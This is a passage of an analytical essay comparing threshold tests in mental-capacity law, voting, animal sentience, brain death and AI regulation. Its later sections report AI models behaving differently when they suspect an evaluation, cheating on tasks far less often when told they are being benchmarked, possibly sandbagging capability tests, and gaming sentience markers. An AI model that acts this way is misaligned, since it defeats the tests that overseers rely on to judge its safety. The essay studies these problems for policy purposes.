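Companies that test AI models face a similar choice about where to account for the stakes. A capability threshold resembles a functional test because it concerns what a model can do. A company could instead estimate the harm that releasing the model would cause and act when the estimate passed a set limit. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung call such a limit a risk threshold in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, the limit might be a given increase in the probability of a cyberattack of a given cost.

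Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, since a capability matters only because of the harm it could lead to. Two equally capable models can differ greatly in risk if one company guards its model closely and another lets anyone download and modify the weights. But risk is much harder to estimate. Suppose a company must multiply the number of people who would attempt an attack, the extra chance of success the model gives them and the damage a success would do. If it knows each figure only to within a factor of three, its answer could be 27 times too high or too low. A test of the model's abilities involves only part of that uncertainty.

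They therefore recommend that companies use risk estimates to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a particular model. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies could use them more directly in these decisions.

Under this arrangement, the stakes affect how the rule is written but not how the tester applies it. At the top level of Drane's scale, by contrast, the assessor judges how dangerous and irrational the patient's choice is during the assessment itself. A legislature could copy the AI proposal by setting a higher standard of understanding for a named class of decisions and applying it equally to patients who accept and patients who refuse. It would still have to justify taking more decisions away from people whose abilities had not changed. A company that demands stronger safeguards for a model because the danger has grown does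 not face that objection, since it is not overruling anyone's choice about their own life.

The proposal's weakness is that a threshold set in advance can become outdated. If there are more attackers or defences improve, the same capability carries a different risk, and the company has to estimate that risk again, which it had hoped to avoid.

### Who sets the cost ratio

The legal scholar Elyn Saks asked of the sliding scale, "who is to define harm?" A surgeon may think that survival is worth the loss of a leg, but C thought it was not. However well C understands gangrene, he needs exceptional ability to refuse amputation if the surgeon's valuation sets the standard, but very little if his own does, because refusal is then the safer choice.

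Research ethics committees show the same variation. A researcher told Relias Media, in *Tool measures capacity of Alzheimer's patients to give consent for research*, that the cut-off for capacity could depend on a study's risks, but that different committees assess the same study's risks very differently. A patient might therefore be judged capable of consenting to a trial at one hospital but not to the same trial at another.

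In medicine, the patient bears most of the harm from either error. She may die because doctors accepted a refusal she lacked the capacity to make, or have to live with an operation she was entitled to refuse. That is a strong reason for her values to determine how the two errors are weighed against each other. The 2005 Act gives her one way to do this by letting her make an advance decision, while she has capacity, to refuse a treatment if she later loses capacity. But someone must still judge whether she had capacity when she made the decision, and most people never make one.

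Her doctors face different consequences. After *Arskaya*, a doctor who accepts a fatal refusal without checking the patient's capacity may have to answer for it, but a patient who recovers after unwanted treatment may never complain. Doctors who set the ratio themselves would therefore have some reason to weigh a missed case of incapacity more heavily than their patients would.

With AI models, the bias is likely to be in the opposite direction. A false alarm delays the company's release and loses it sales, while most of the harm from a miss falls on people who have no say in the release. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. In medicine, no outsider is as obvious a choice, because a regulator who fixed the ratio for every patient would overrule the people who bear the consequences of both errors.

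## The view that a fixed category should replace the test

An institution that trusts nobody to set the cost ratio or to assess people fairly can use a fixed category instead of a test. A fixed category is a group whose members an official can identify without judging what any of them can do or feel, such as adults, or AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Like every general rule, a category sorts some cases wrongly, but it is inexpensive to apply and leaves a prejudiced official no score to adjust.

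### Voting without an exam

Most countries let citizens vote from the age of 18 without testing how well they understand politics. This age limit excludes some 16-year-olds who would vote more thoughtfully than some 50-year-olds. Southern US states, by contrast, once required voters to pass literacy tests, which registrars used to turn away Black citizens. Congress suspended the tests in much of the South in 1965, extended the ban nationwide in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. A better exam would not have solved the problem, because the officials running it would still have helped choose the voters who could remove them from office.

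An age limit gives officials much less to manipulate than a test does. It also treats people more equally than it seems to, since everyone who lives long enough crosses it. A well-informed 17-year-old misses an election or two rather than being excluded for life. She cannot get an exemption by showing that she is unusually mature, but legislators can change the limit, as Austria's did in 2007 when they lowered the voting age to 16.

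Disability is a more troubling category because many people never leave it. A law uses a status test if it denies disabled people the right to make contracts or refuse treatment because of a diagnosis. Functional tests of capacity were meant to be fairer. Some critics want to abolish both kinds of test and put everyone in the same category.

### Legal capacity for everyone

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others". The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the UN body that monitors the treaty, interpreted Article 12 in *General comment No 1* (2014). *General comment No 1* distinguishes mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, which is the standing to hold rights and the power to act on them. A woman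 who owns a house, for example, lacks that power if her signature has no legal effect when she tries to sell it. The committee holds that all people have full legal capacity because they are human, and that even a real lack of decision-making skill cannot justify taking it away.

The committee objects that officials apply functional tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way. It also objects that assessors presume they can accurately judge "the inner-workings of the human mind" and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

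The first objection would hold even if assessors never made a mistake. Doctors and carers see many of the choices that disabled people make, whereas a rich man who ruins himself through foolish investments may never meet an assessor. Suppose two groups are the same size, 5 percent of each cannot make a certain decision, and assessors test only one group. Everyone they overrule will come from that group, and they will miss half of the people who cannot make the decision.

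Research on capacity assessments supports the second objection, at least for people near the threshold. When five physicians judged whether people with mild Alzheimer's disease had capacity, they agreed little more often than they would have by chance, and a patient's right to refuse surgery should not depend on which physician does the assessment.

The committee wants states to replace testing with support. A disabled person might choose someone she trusts to explain her options, or a bank might have to provide information that she can understand. She can also record her wishes in advance and specify when the document takes effect, so that nobody has to assess her capacity first. If others cannot find out what she wants after significant efforts, they should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests. The committee also defends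 her right to take risks and make mistakes. It wants states to abolish every arrangement that removes legal capacity, even for a single decision, so it does not accept support as an addition to guardianship.

This view is hardest to apply to people who cannot express any choice. Series and Nilsson (2018), in *Article 12 CRPD*, describe how the chairman of the treaty negotiations pressed disability organisations on such cases. They answered that support could range from zero to 100 percent. He asked whether 100 percent support was not the same as substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person. They replied that they did not want to legitimise guardianship, and that a need for 100 percent support would become 99 percent, then 98. The need may fall in this way for someone who is learning to manage her own money, but that does not help a doctor who must decide today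 how to treat a patient in a coma.

The negotiators left the treaty silent on whether it allows substitute decision-making. Eight countries, including Canada and Australia, declared when they ratified the treaty that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making or similar arrangements. The committee's reading has also had little influence on the European Court of Human Rights. Çalı and Skander Galand find in *A Tale of Disregard?* that the court is willing to cite the treaty but disregards the committee's interpretations of it.

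### Whether a functional test can comply

*Achieving CRPD Compliance* (Martin, Michalowski and colleagues, 2014), a report to the British Ministry of Justice, argues that a functional test can comply with the convention because a rule can affect one group more than others without discriminating against it. A test for firefighters excludes many people with mobility disabilities, but it would be absurd to ban every test of that kind. A rule that affects groups unequally is justified if it has a legitimate aim, relies on an objective difference between people and is a reasonable means to the aim.

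Martin and colleagues argue that the functional test in the Mental Capacity Act meets all three conditions. It is meant to protect people's lives and health as well as their freedom to choose, as is the convention. It relies on an objective difference, since a person in a persistent coma cannot decide how to spend her money and most people can. To show that the test is also a reasonable means, they imagine two severely ill patients who refuse a medicine with unpleasant side effects. One understands that the medicine could cure her potentially fatal illness, while the other cannot understand this even with support. They argue that accepting the second patient's refusal would not respect her autonomy, because she has not really weighed the options, and might deny her an equal right to life.

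The committee wrote that mental capacity is not an objective phenomenon because it depends on social and political contexts. Martin and colleagues reply that unemployment also depends on such contexts, yet there is an objective difference between high and low unemployment.

This reply shows that a lack of capacity can be real, but the committee also doubts that assessors can measure it. Statisticians have agreed methods for counting the unemployed, whereas physicians have no independent measure of capacity and often disagree about borderline patients. The argument for the functional test is therefore most convincing when a patient clearly cannot understand or communicate at all, and least convincing when the verdict depends on how well she weighs information, which assessors find hardest to judge.

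Martin and colleagues accept that one condition in the Act discriminates, the requirement that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain caused the inability to decide. If two people failed the functional test in the same way, the law would let others overrule only the one with an impairment. Their report recommends deleting this condition. It also recommends that whoever decides for a person should normally follow her wishes if they can find out what these are.

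Deleting the condition would remove a category from the law and leave only the test, the opposite of what the committee wants. The change would treat disabled people more equally, but partly by letting courts and doctors overrule more people who are not disabled.

### Countries that abolished guardianship

According to Series and Nilsson, no country had completely abolished substitute decision-making by 2018, but several in Latin America have made substantial progress toward doing so. *A Four-Speed Reform* (Constantino Caycho and Bregaglio Lazarte, 2023) compares nine countries there. All nine recognise the legal capacity of disabled people, but the paper lists only Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru as having eliminated guardianship. In Argentina, a judge can still restrict what people with a serious addiction or mental disorder may do if they might otherwise harm themselves or their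 property.

In 2018, Peru changed its civil code to end guardianship on grounds of disability and create a system in which people can have supporters to help them make decisions. Mad in America's *Peruvian Legal Capacity Reform* welcomed the change as unique in the world, but noted that Peruvian courts can still appoint guardians for a few groups, including people addicted to drugs or alcohol and people in a coma who did not choose a supporter beforehand.

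The Peruvian legal scholars Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho (2023), in *La capacidad jurídica en la jurisprudencia peruana*, reviewed 34 court decisions under the new law and concluded that the reform had mostly changed the terminology. Judges appointed "supports" where they had once appointed guardians, and the supporter's will still replaced the disabled person's. They blame judges' poor understanding of the reform, not the reform itself. Colombia, which ended guardianship in 2019, has also struggled with judges who do not know its new law well.

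Training could correct some of this, but part of the problem is harder to remove. Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho themselves think a court should be able to impose a supporter in exceptional cases, when someone needs to carry out a legal act but cannot understand what it is. A judge who decides whether a person is in that position is applying a functional test.

The reform still changes what happens after the test. A Peruvian supporter who has to interpret someone's will must consider her life history, what she has said in similar situations and what the people she trusts know about her. A guardian who acts on his own view of her best interests does not have to decide as she would have. The supporter's duty benefits her, and a country could adopt it without claiming to have stopped testing people.

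### Presuming that all animals are conscious

Kristin Andrews wants scientists to stop using markers to sort conscious animals from unconscious ones. Her main example is the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which Elizabeth Irvine also used to question Birch and colleagues' eight criteria. An online repost of Quaid's *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* (2025), a summary of Andrews's paper, adds a passage from the paper in which she says the worm meets four of the criteria, enough to count as substantial evidence of sentience. The worm has receptors for harmful stimuli and brain regions that integrate information, reacts to heat differently after morphine, and learns by association.

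Andrews explains in *New paper in Mind & Language* that this leaves scientists with three options. They can accept that the worm is conscious, reject some of the markers, or stop relying on markers to decide which animals are conscious. She prefers the third, in which scientists would assume that all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ, until they have a theory secure enough to support a reliable test.

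In *What is it like to be a crab?*, Andrews notes that modern research on consciousness began with a similar assumption. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch took it for granted that some mammals are conscious and thought it unhelpful to argue about whether octopuses, flies or worms are. She thinks this led scientists to study brains that are too complicated, like taking apart an electric calculator to learn how machines add when they could have started with an abacus.

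Birch had already rejected a similar presumption for animal protection law, arguing that research would hardly affect which animals the law covered. Andrews is proposing a working hypothesis for scientists, which does not commit a government to regulating experiments on worms. She also thinks the hypothesis could fail in some cases, writing in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

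It is unclear how a study could show this. In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding compares researchers who build a theory of consciousness from human brains to someone who has studied only corkscrews. That person might conclude that a bottle opener needs a screw, until he sees an air pump open a bottle. He could correct his theory by trying more openers. Researchers cannot do the same with animals, because they may need a general theory to know which animals are conscious, and need to know which animals are conscious to build that theory. A study would be more likely to succeed if consciousness has a specific function, because an experiment could then show that an animal does not perform it.

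Branding counts Andrews among those who think that missing markers are no evidence about whether an animal is conscious. That view is too strong, since the absence of an informative marker must lower the probability of consciousness at least slightly. But if the effect is always slight, no experiment will exempt an animal from the presumption, and Birch's objection holds for any law based on that presumption.

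Even if a law covered every animal, officials would still need research to find out whether stunning spares a crab pain, or whether a worm has any interests that laboratory work could harm. A presumption that covers every animal is therefore tolerable when the duties are as light as those in Britain's 2022 Act, under which a committee may comment on policy. It would be a poor basis for licensing every experiment, because it would put worms and octopuses under the same restrictions even though the evidence about them is very different.

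### Laws against AI personhood

At least three US states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also covers animals, plants, land and bodies of water. Under such a law, an AI system cannot gain personhood by passing a test of its abilities or feelings, although a later legislature can repeal the law. These legislatures draw the same line as the UN committee, also regardless of ability, but they use it to exclude everything on their lists rather than to include every human.

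A legal person can hold rights, own property and sue. Legal personhood has little to do with sentience, since companies are legal persons but feel nothing, and British law protects crabs, which are not legal persons. A state can therefore deny personhood to AI systems and still forbid developers to mistreat them if evidence ever suggests that they can suffer. Denying them personhood also makes it harder for a company to argue that its AI system, rather than the company, is responsible for some harm.

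For now, these laws probably do little damage even if some AI system is sentient, as long as officials do not treat them as a finding that the system is not sentient. Their weakness is that an AI system they cover can never leave its category, however strong the evidence about it becomes, whereas a 17-year-old who is too young to vote will be able to next year.

### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

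Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable AI models often sort them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places stricter duties on its developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

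Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but developers can measure it easily and forecast it early in development, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The researchers recommend using compute as a first filter to find models that need closer scrutiny, and capability tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. The filter spares small developers the expense of testing models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. It also raises the share of dangerous models among those tested, so a positive result is more likely to be correct.

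The two laws differ in whether a developer above the compute threshold can avoid the category. Under the EU Act, the developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the European Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it. The threshold is therefore a default that evidence about the model can overturn in either direction. California's law makes the threshold part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer above it cannot avoid the category by showing that its model is harmless.

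A compute threshold becomes outdated quickly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, a company triples the efficiency of its algorithms every year, so after two years it needs a ninth as many operations to train an equally capable model. Matching a model that once took 5 × 10^25 operations would then take about 5.6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold.

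Over time, the threshold also covers models that nobody had in mind when lawmakers set it. If a developer triples the computing power it uses for training every year, its training runs grow from 2 × 10^24 operations to 1.8 × 10^25 in two years and exceed the threshold, even if the resulting model is unremarkable by then. Raising the threshold would exempt that model but would also exempt more of the efficient ones, so no single figure can correct both errors. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, without adding to the training total.

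The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold, and a California agency must review the state's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. Revision helps, but regulators can only tell where the new threshold should be by testing what models on either side of it can do. A compute threshold can therefore reduce the number of capability tests but cannot replace them all.

### Counting the cases a category gets wrong

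We can use the Swiss study of 157 medical patients to compare a category with a test if we assume the senior psychiatrist was right that 14 of them were incapable. As before, a miss leaves the decision with an incapable patient.

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Harm if the errors are equally bad | Harm if a miss is 4 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient decides | 14 | 0 | 14 | 56 |
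| Experienced clinicians assess each patient | 6 | 5 | 11 | 29 |
| A questionnaire decides | 9 | 12 | 21 | 48 |
| No patient decides | 0 | 143 | 143 | 143 |

Compared with letting every patient decide, the clinicians' assessments prevent 8 misses and cause 5 false alarms, so they do less harm if a miss is more than 0.625 times as bad as a false alarm. The questionnaire prevents only 5 misses and causes 12 false alarms, so it does less harm only if a miss is more than 2.4 times as bad. Whether a category is better than a test therefore depends heavily on which test an institution would use.

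These figures leave out the indignity of having to prove that one can run one's own life. Suppose each assessment does a twentieth as much harm as wrongly overruling someone. Assessing all 157 patients then adds about as much harm as wrongly overruling 8 of them, and the clinicians' assessments are worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Hospitals can reduce this harm by assessing only patients whose capacity is in doubt. But if they doubt disabled patients more readily than others, they bring back the discrimination that the UN committee objects to.

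The committee would reject the calculation because it does not accept the psychiatrist's verdict as a reason to overrule anyone, and it regards legal capacity as a right that no number of prevented misses can outweigh. Anyone who agrees will prefer the category however accurate the test becomes. But someone who thinks a preventable death can be worse than a wrongly overruled refusal has reason to keep a test for serious decisions, overrule only people who clearly fail it, and offer support first.

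For voting, a fixed category is better than a test in nearly every respect. One mistaken vote does little harm, an exam for millions of people would be expensive, and the officials in charge of it would have an interest in the results. With AI models, failing to detect a dangerous one could be catastrophic, and testing burdens a company rather than a person's dignity, so a category should only decide which models to test.

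Categories also differ in how easily people can move out of them. Unlike a voter, who cannot change her date of birth, a developer can stay under a threshold of 10^25 operations by stopping training just short of it.

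## What happens once people know what a test triggers

People who face a behavioral test can try to change its result, much as a developer can stop training just short of a compute threshold. Gaming means changing a test result because of what it triggers, without changing the underlying fact to match.

An institution that knows what a test triggers may also bend the rule if it dislikes the required action. If it does act, the public may take the action as proof of the fact the test was meant to establish.

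### Attics full of unread books

Children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books, so a school could use the number of books to choose its pupils. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with unread books.

"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his attributes, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes them only if the cost is less than 2. Jury wants her verdicts to be right about his original attributes, so she has to account for his response when she chooses the rule.

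Suppose a school wants to admit children whose parents own at least 100 books. Books cost £5 each and a place is worth £200 to every family, so parents will buy up to 39 books, for £195, but not 40. If the school sets its threshold at 100, families with 61 to 99 books will buy enough to qualify. If it sets the threshold at 139, a family with 100 books will buy 39 and get in, but a family with 99 would need 40 and won't buy them. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule. But families with 100 to 138 books have to buy some they don't need.

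This solution works only because the families are alike. No single threshold is right for both a family that values a place at £400 and one that can spend no more than £45. The first will buy up to 79 books, so it can get in with only 60 of its own. The second can buy only 9, so it needs 130 to start with.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule if the costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do when going from 50 books to 100 costs only the price of the extra books. With more complicated costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that merely can't be improved by small changes. An institution that uses a single score may avoid these problems,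 but it still has to estimate what gaming costs the people it tests. A rough estimate can be enough. Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier on spam from a Brazilian social network even when they had misjudged the spammers' costs.

Their model is too harsh on some kinds of adaptation. Jury judges people by their original attributes, so passing a driver who responds to the limit by drinking less would count as a mistake.

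A fairly small amount of gaming can ruin a test. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the lenient cut-off caught 95 of the 100 cases with the property and resulted in 370 units of harm, compared with 900 for acting in every case. If 27 of those 95 learned to pass, there would be 32 misses instead of 5, and the harm would rise to 910, so the institution would do better to drop the test and act in every case.

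### Crabs, defendants and patients

An advantage of using behavioral criteria for animals is that publishing the criteria does not make the animals' behavior less informative, whatever the criteria are worth as evidence of sentience. Crabs do not start tending their wounds because Parliament protects animals that do.

But the people who study and sell crabs can respond. An untested criterion adds nothing to the 2021 review's count, so an industry that expects protection to be expensive has a reason not to fund the experiments.

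American courts do not try criminal defendants who cannot understand the proceedings or help a lawyer with the defence, and often send them to hospital for treatment instead. Some defendants feign a mental disorder to avoid or delay a trial. *Gender and Malingering in Defendants Deemed Incompetent to Stand Trial* (Nesbit-Bartsch, McDermott and Warburton, 2021) examined the records of 1,748 patients at a Californian state hospital whom courts had found incompetent. Evaluators at the hospital suspected 381 of them, or 22 percent, of feigning. If the evaluators were right and these patients were competent, more than a fifth of the courts' findings of incompetence in this group were wrong.

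The true rate could be much lower. The hospital eventually returned 8.6 percent of the men and 1.8 percent of the women to court as competent with a diagnosis of malingering, the clinical term for feigning illness for gain. Estimates cited in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* range from about 5 percent among ordinary patients to more than 50 percent in some legal settings.

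Feigning seems to increase with the stakes. The evaluators suspected feigning in over 35 percent of patients charged with murder or robbery, which carry long sentences in California, but in less than 19 percent of the others. Some of this difference may come from the evaluators, who may have expected people facing long sentences to feign and who recorded their opinions on a form that also listed the charge.

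People who feign incapacity can overdo it. McDermott also led a study of 486 patients, summarised in Palo Alto University's *High Base Rate of Feigning Detected Among Defendants Committed for Competency Restoration*. Patients whom further testing confirmed as feigning had much lower competence scores than the rest. A rule that treats every score below a cut-off as incapacity is therefore least reliable for the lowest scores.

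A patient who wants to refuse surgery has the opposite incentive, to seem capable. Ability is much harder to fake than inability. If she rehearses an explanation of the risks until she can answer any question about them, she has largely come to understand them. But she could still hide a delusion that stops her from using that information, so the ability to weigh information is easier to fake than the ability to understand it.

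### Models that have read the criteria

Tests of AI capability have the same asymmetry. A model might hide its ability to give correct laboratory advice, but it cannot fake that ability. Tests of sentience are easier to game because a system can produce the behavior without having the feeling.

Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews disagree about how to use markers in animals, but both have warned that language models can game them. A language model's training text may include the scientists' own lists of criteria, whereas a crab does not learn to guard a wound by reading about it. A model can game the markers without intending to deceive anyone, because its training rewards it for writing as people do, and people say that they have feelings.

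Test results can become much weaker evidence once people know what they trigger. Suppose a model with feelings would describe pain convincingly in 95 percent of tests, and one without feelings in 90 percent. A convincing description would then raise a 5 percent probability of sentience only to about 5.3 percent. Developers might also train a model to deny having feelings if an admission brought expensive duties, and a denial would then be equally weak evidence.

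Evaluators who suspect a defendant of feigning confusion can look for inconsistencies, for example by watching how he behaves on the ward when he thinks nobody is assessing him. Someone who is really confused is usually confused outside the interview too. A language model's training shapes its behavior everywhere, so consistency is much weaker evidence that the behavior comes from a feeling.

### Models that suspect a test

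An AI model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in nearly every case of one test, an unreleased model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

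A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the test only if it changes what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, during long tasks in which they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six behaved worse in the evaluations, although one might expect models to behave better under observation.

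The two OpenAI researchers then varied what they told the models. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was testing made a large one, and a false statement moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between evaluation and real use. A test may therefore still work when a model suspects it is being tested but fail once the model knows what the testers are looking for, which is easier to learn when thresholds are published.

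*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern in a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task with an obvious way to cheat, the model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same sentence reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was small and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result is also compatible with OpenAI's, since the added sentence hinted at what the benchmark measured. But if a rule required extra safeguards for any model that cheated in more than 10 percent of attempts, adding that sentence to the test would have exempted Fable 5.2.

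These experiments concern how models behave, whereas most capability thresholds concern what models can do. A model would game a capability test by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 report by the AI Security Institute, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. The Institute's report came out almost a year before Fable 5.2. If models do begin to sandbag unprompted, tests will miss capabilities that the models have.

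### What ministers did about crabs

Institutions can get around their own rules by weakening or postponing the action that a result triggers. British ministers quickly added crabs and their relatives to the sentience bill, but they have been much slower to change how the animals are treated.

The government's next substantial step was its Animal Welfare Strategy of December 2025, in which it promised guidance on which methods of killing decapods comply with existing law. It said the guidance would make clear that live boiling is not acceptable. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports that a foundation had already pressed the legal argument on Defra and made clear that it would sue if necessary. The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* reports that the strategy did not ban boiling or set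 a date for a ban, and that restaurants had received no guidance when the article appeared.

Species Unite's *Boiling lobsters alive to be banned in England after recognition of sentience* reports that the 2021 reviewers also made detailed recommendations on storing and transporting live decapods, and proposed a ban on selling them to people without the skill to handle them. Four years later, Fish Farmer's *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare* quotes the government's plan for the supply chain, which was to "develop the evidence base". Birch would accept such a delay only for urgent research, with protection as the default.

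Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?* reports that Defra aims to achieve the strategy's goals by 2030 and that it applies only to England. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Animal Law Foundation was still writing to the Welsh government about what the 2022 Act means for killing crabs and lobsters in Wales.

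It is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed to any of this. The promised guidance interprets slaughter rules that already existed, so ministers could have issued it without the 2022 Act. The Act probably made it harder for them to argue that a crab's suffering was no concern of the law. But the threat of a lawsuit may have influenced them as much, and a threshold that needs a lawsuit to produce action is not working as a trigger.

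The Mental Capacity Act 2005 attaches firmer consequences to its test, but professionals bent that rule too. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2014 thought well of it but found that staff often assessed capacity poorly or not at all. Many doctors remained paternalistic and many social care workers avoided risk, so people were kept from making decisions they were entitled to make. Other staff used the presumption of capacity as a reason to leave vulnerable people without help. The Act therefore led to both false alarms and misses, depending on whether staff wanted to intervene.

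### Testers with a stake in the result

Parties with a stake in the result can also influence the test itself. Anthropic revised the policy that bound it and published "less than a factor of 2" when one indicator was 1.97, but a company with no stake in the result might have made the same choices. To show that a tester's interests change the results, researchers need to compare testers with different interests.

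American courts provide a little evidence of this kind. A prisoner who is not mentally competent cannot lawfully be executed, so the state has reason to suspect feigning. *Analyzing the Successful Incompetent to Be Executed Cases in the United States* examines prisoners who were found incompetent. In 6 of the 21 cases with usable records, at least one expert had raised the possibility of feigning, usually one hired by the prosecution. Biased testing would produce this pattern, but prosecutors may also choose experts who are already sceptical. The sample also leaves out cases in which courts accepted the sceptics' view, because it includes only successful claims.

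Testers' judgments can also differ from test scores when the testers have nothing to gain. The Californian hospital did not share its admission interviews with the courts. On a standard screening interview for feigning, 32 percent of men and 28 percent of women reached the cut-off, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the evaluators suspected 24 percent of the men of feigning and only 15 percent of the women. Nesbit-Bartsch and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in symptoms and arrest records, but they do not rule out bias against men. Relying on the cut-off alone would have treated the two groups more alike, although the interview's designers meant it only as a reason to investigate further.

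A company can get the result it wants without falsifying anything. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 95 percent of the time. If the company runs five independent versions and relies on the most favourable result, it will clear a dangerous model about 23 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if it runs only one.

### The bedside test for death

When an institution acts on a test result, people may come to believe that the result is proof. The 2025 strategy, as quoted by The Staff Canteen, said the Sentience Act recognises that decapods are "sentient beings capable of experiencing pain and suffering". Politicians have a reason to present a precaution as a finding. In a poll cited by Restaurant Online, almost 80 percent of British people thought it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if they feel pain, so a minister who says the animals do feel pain has public support.

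The mistake matters when someone uses the supposed finding for another purpose. A 20 percent chance that a species is sentient may justify a light duty but not a heavy one, and an official who thinks science has shown the species to be sentient will impose both.

Brain death is an older case with greater consequences. A ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after her brain has stopped working. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, under which a person is dead once she has irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain". Doctors test for the second condition at the bedside, mainly by checking whether the patient responds, has brainstem reflexes, or can breathe without the ventilator. If she meets the criteria, they may withdraw treatment, and surgeons may remove her organs for transplant.

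The bedside criteria do not quite match the statute, which requires the loss of all functions of the entire brain. Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, reports that up to half of the patients who meet the criteria still have some function in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control how much water the body loses.

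Some scholars argue that the statute does not match biological death either. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* (Joffe, Khaira and de Caen, 2021) describes bodies that continued to heal wounds, fight infections, go through puberty or carry a pregnancy after a diagnosis of brain death. One boy met the criteria at age four, and his heart beat for another 20 years, mostly at home. These cases contradict the usual justification for calling such patients dead, which was that a body without a working brain stops functioning as a whole and soon falls apart.

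*Death and legal fictions* (Shah, Truog and Miller, 2011) concludes that the law relies on unacknowledged fictions, but considers most of the resulting medical practice ethical. *Piercing the Veil* (Shah, 2015) defines a legal fiction as something the law treats as true for a particular purpose although it is known to be false or not known to be true, such as the idea that companies are persons. *Changing the Conversation About Brain Death* (Truog and Miller) compares "legally dead" with "legally blind", a status the law gives to many people who can see a little. On this account, meeting the bedside criteria triggers the legal status of being dead.

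James Bernat, a neurologist, replies that the criteria do identify death. *Refinements in the Organism as a Whole Rationale for Brain Death* defines death as the permanent end of the organism as a whole, which depends on a few critical functions such as awareness and the control of breathing and circulation. Machines can keep parts of a body alive after those functions have ended, just as a transplanted kidney can outlive its donor. To support this, Bernat imagines that surgeons separate a man's head from his body and keep both alive. If the head can still think and talk, most people would say that the man is where the head is. The headless body resembles a brain-dead patient. Bernat regards the remaining hypothalamic function as minor and would amend the statute to require the loss of the brain's major functions.

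Joffe and colleagues reply by citing patients whose spinal cords have been cut high in the neck. These patients' brains no longer control most of their bodies, but nobody thinks the bodies have stopped being organisms. This is a strong reply to the claim that a body needs its brain to function as a whole, but a weaker one to the claim that awareness is one of the critical functions, because these patients are still aware. The two sides largely agree about what brain-dead bodies can do but disagree about which functions make something a living organism, so further examination of patients is unlikely to settle the dispute.

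Doctors can use the brain death criteria to decide when to stop treatment without settling whether the patient is dead. But calling a patient dead has many other consequences. Shah would not apply the fiction that brain-dead patients are dead when families have religious or moral objections, when the patient is pregnant, or in decisions about medical research or insurance for longer care. Her exceptions make sense if brain death is a trigger for particular actions, but they look arbitrary if it is a finding that the patient has died.

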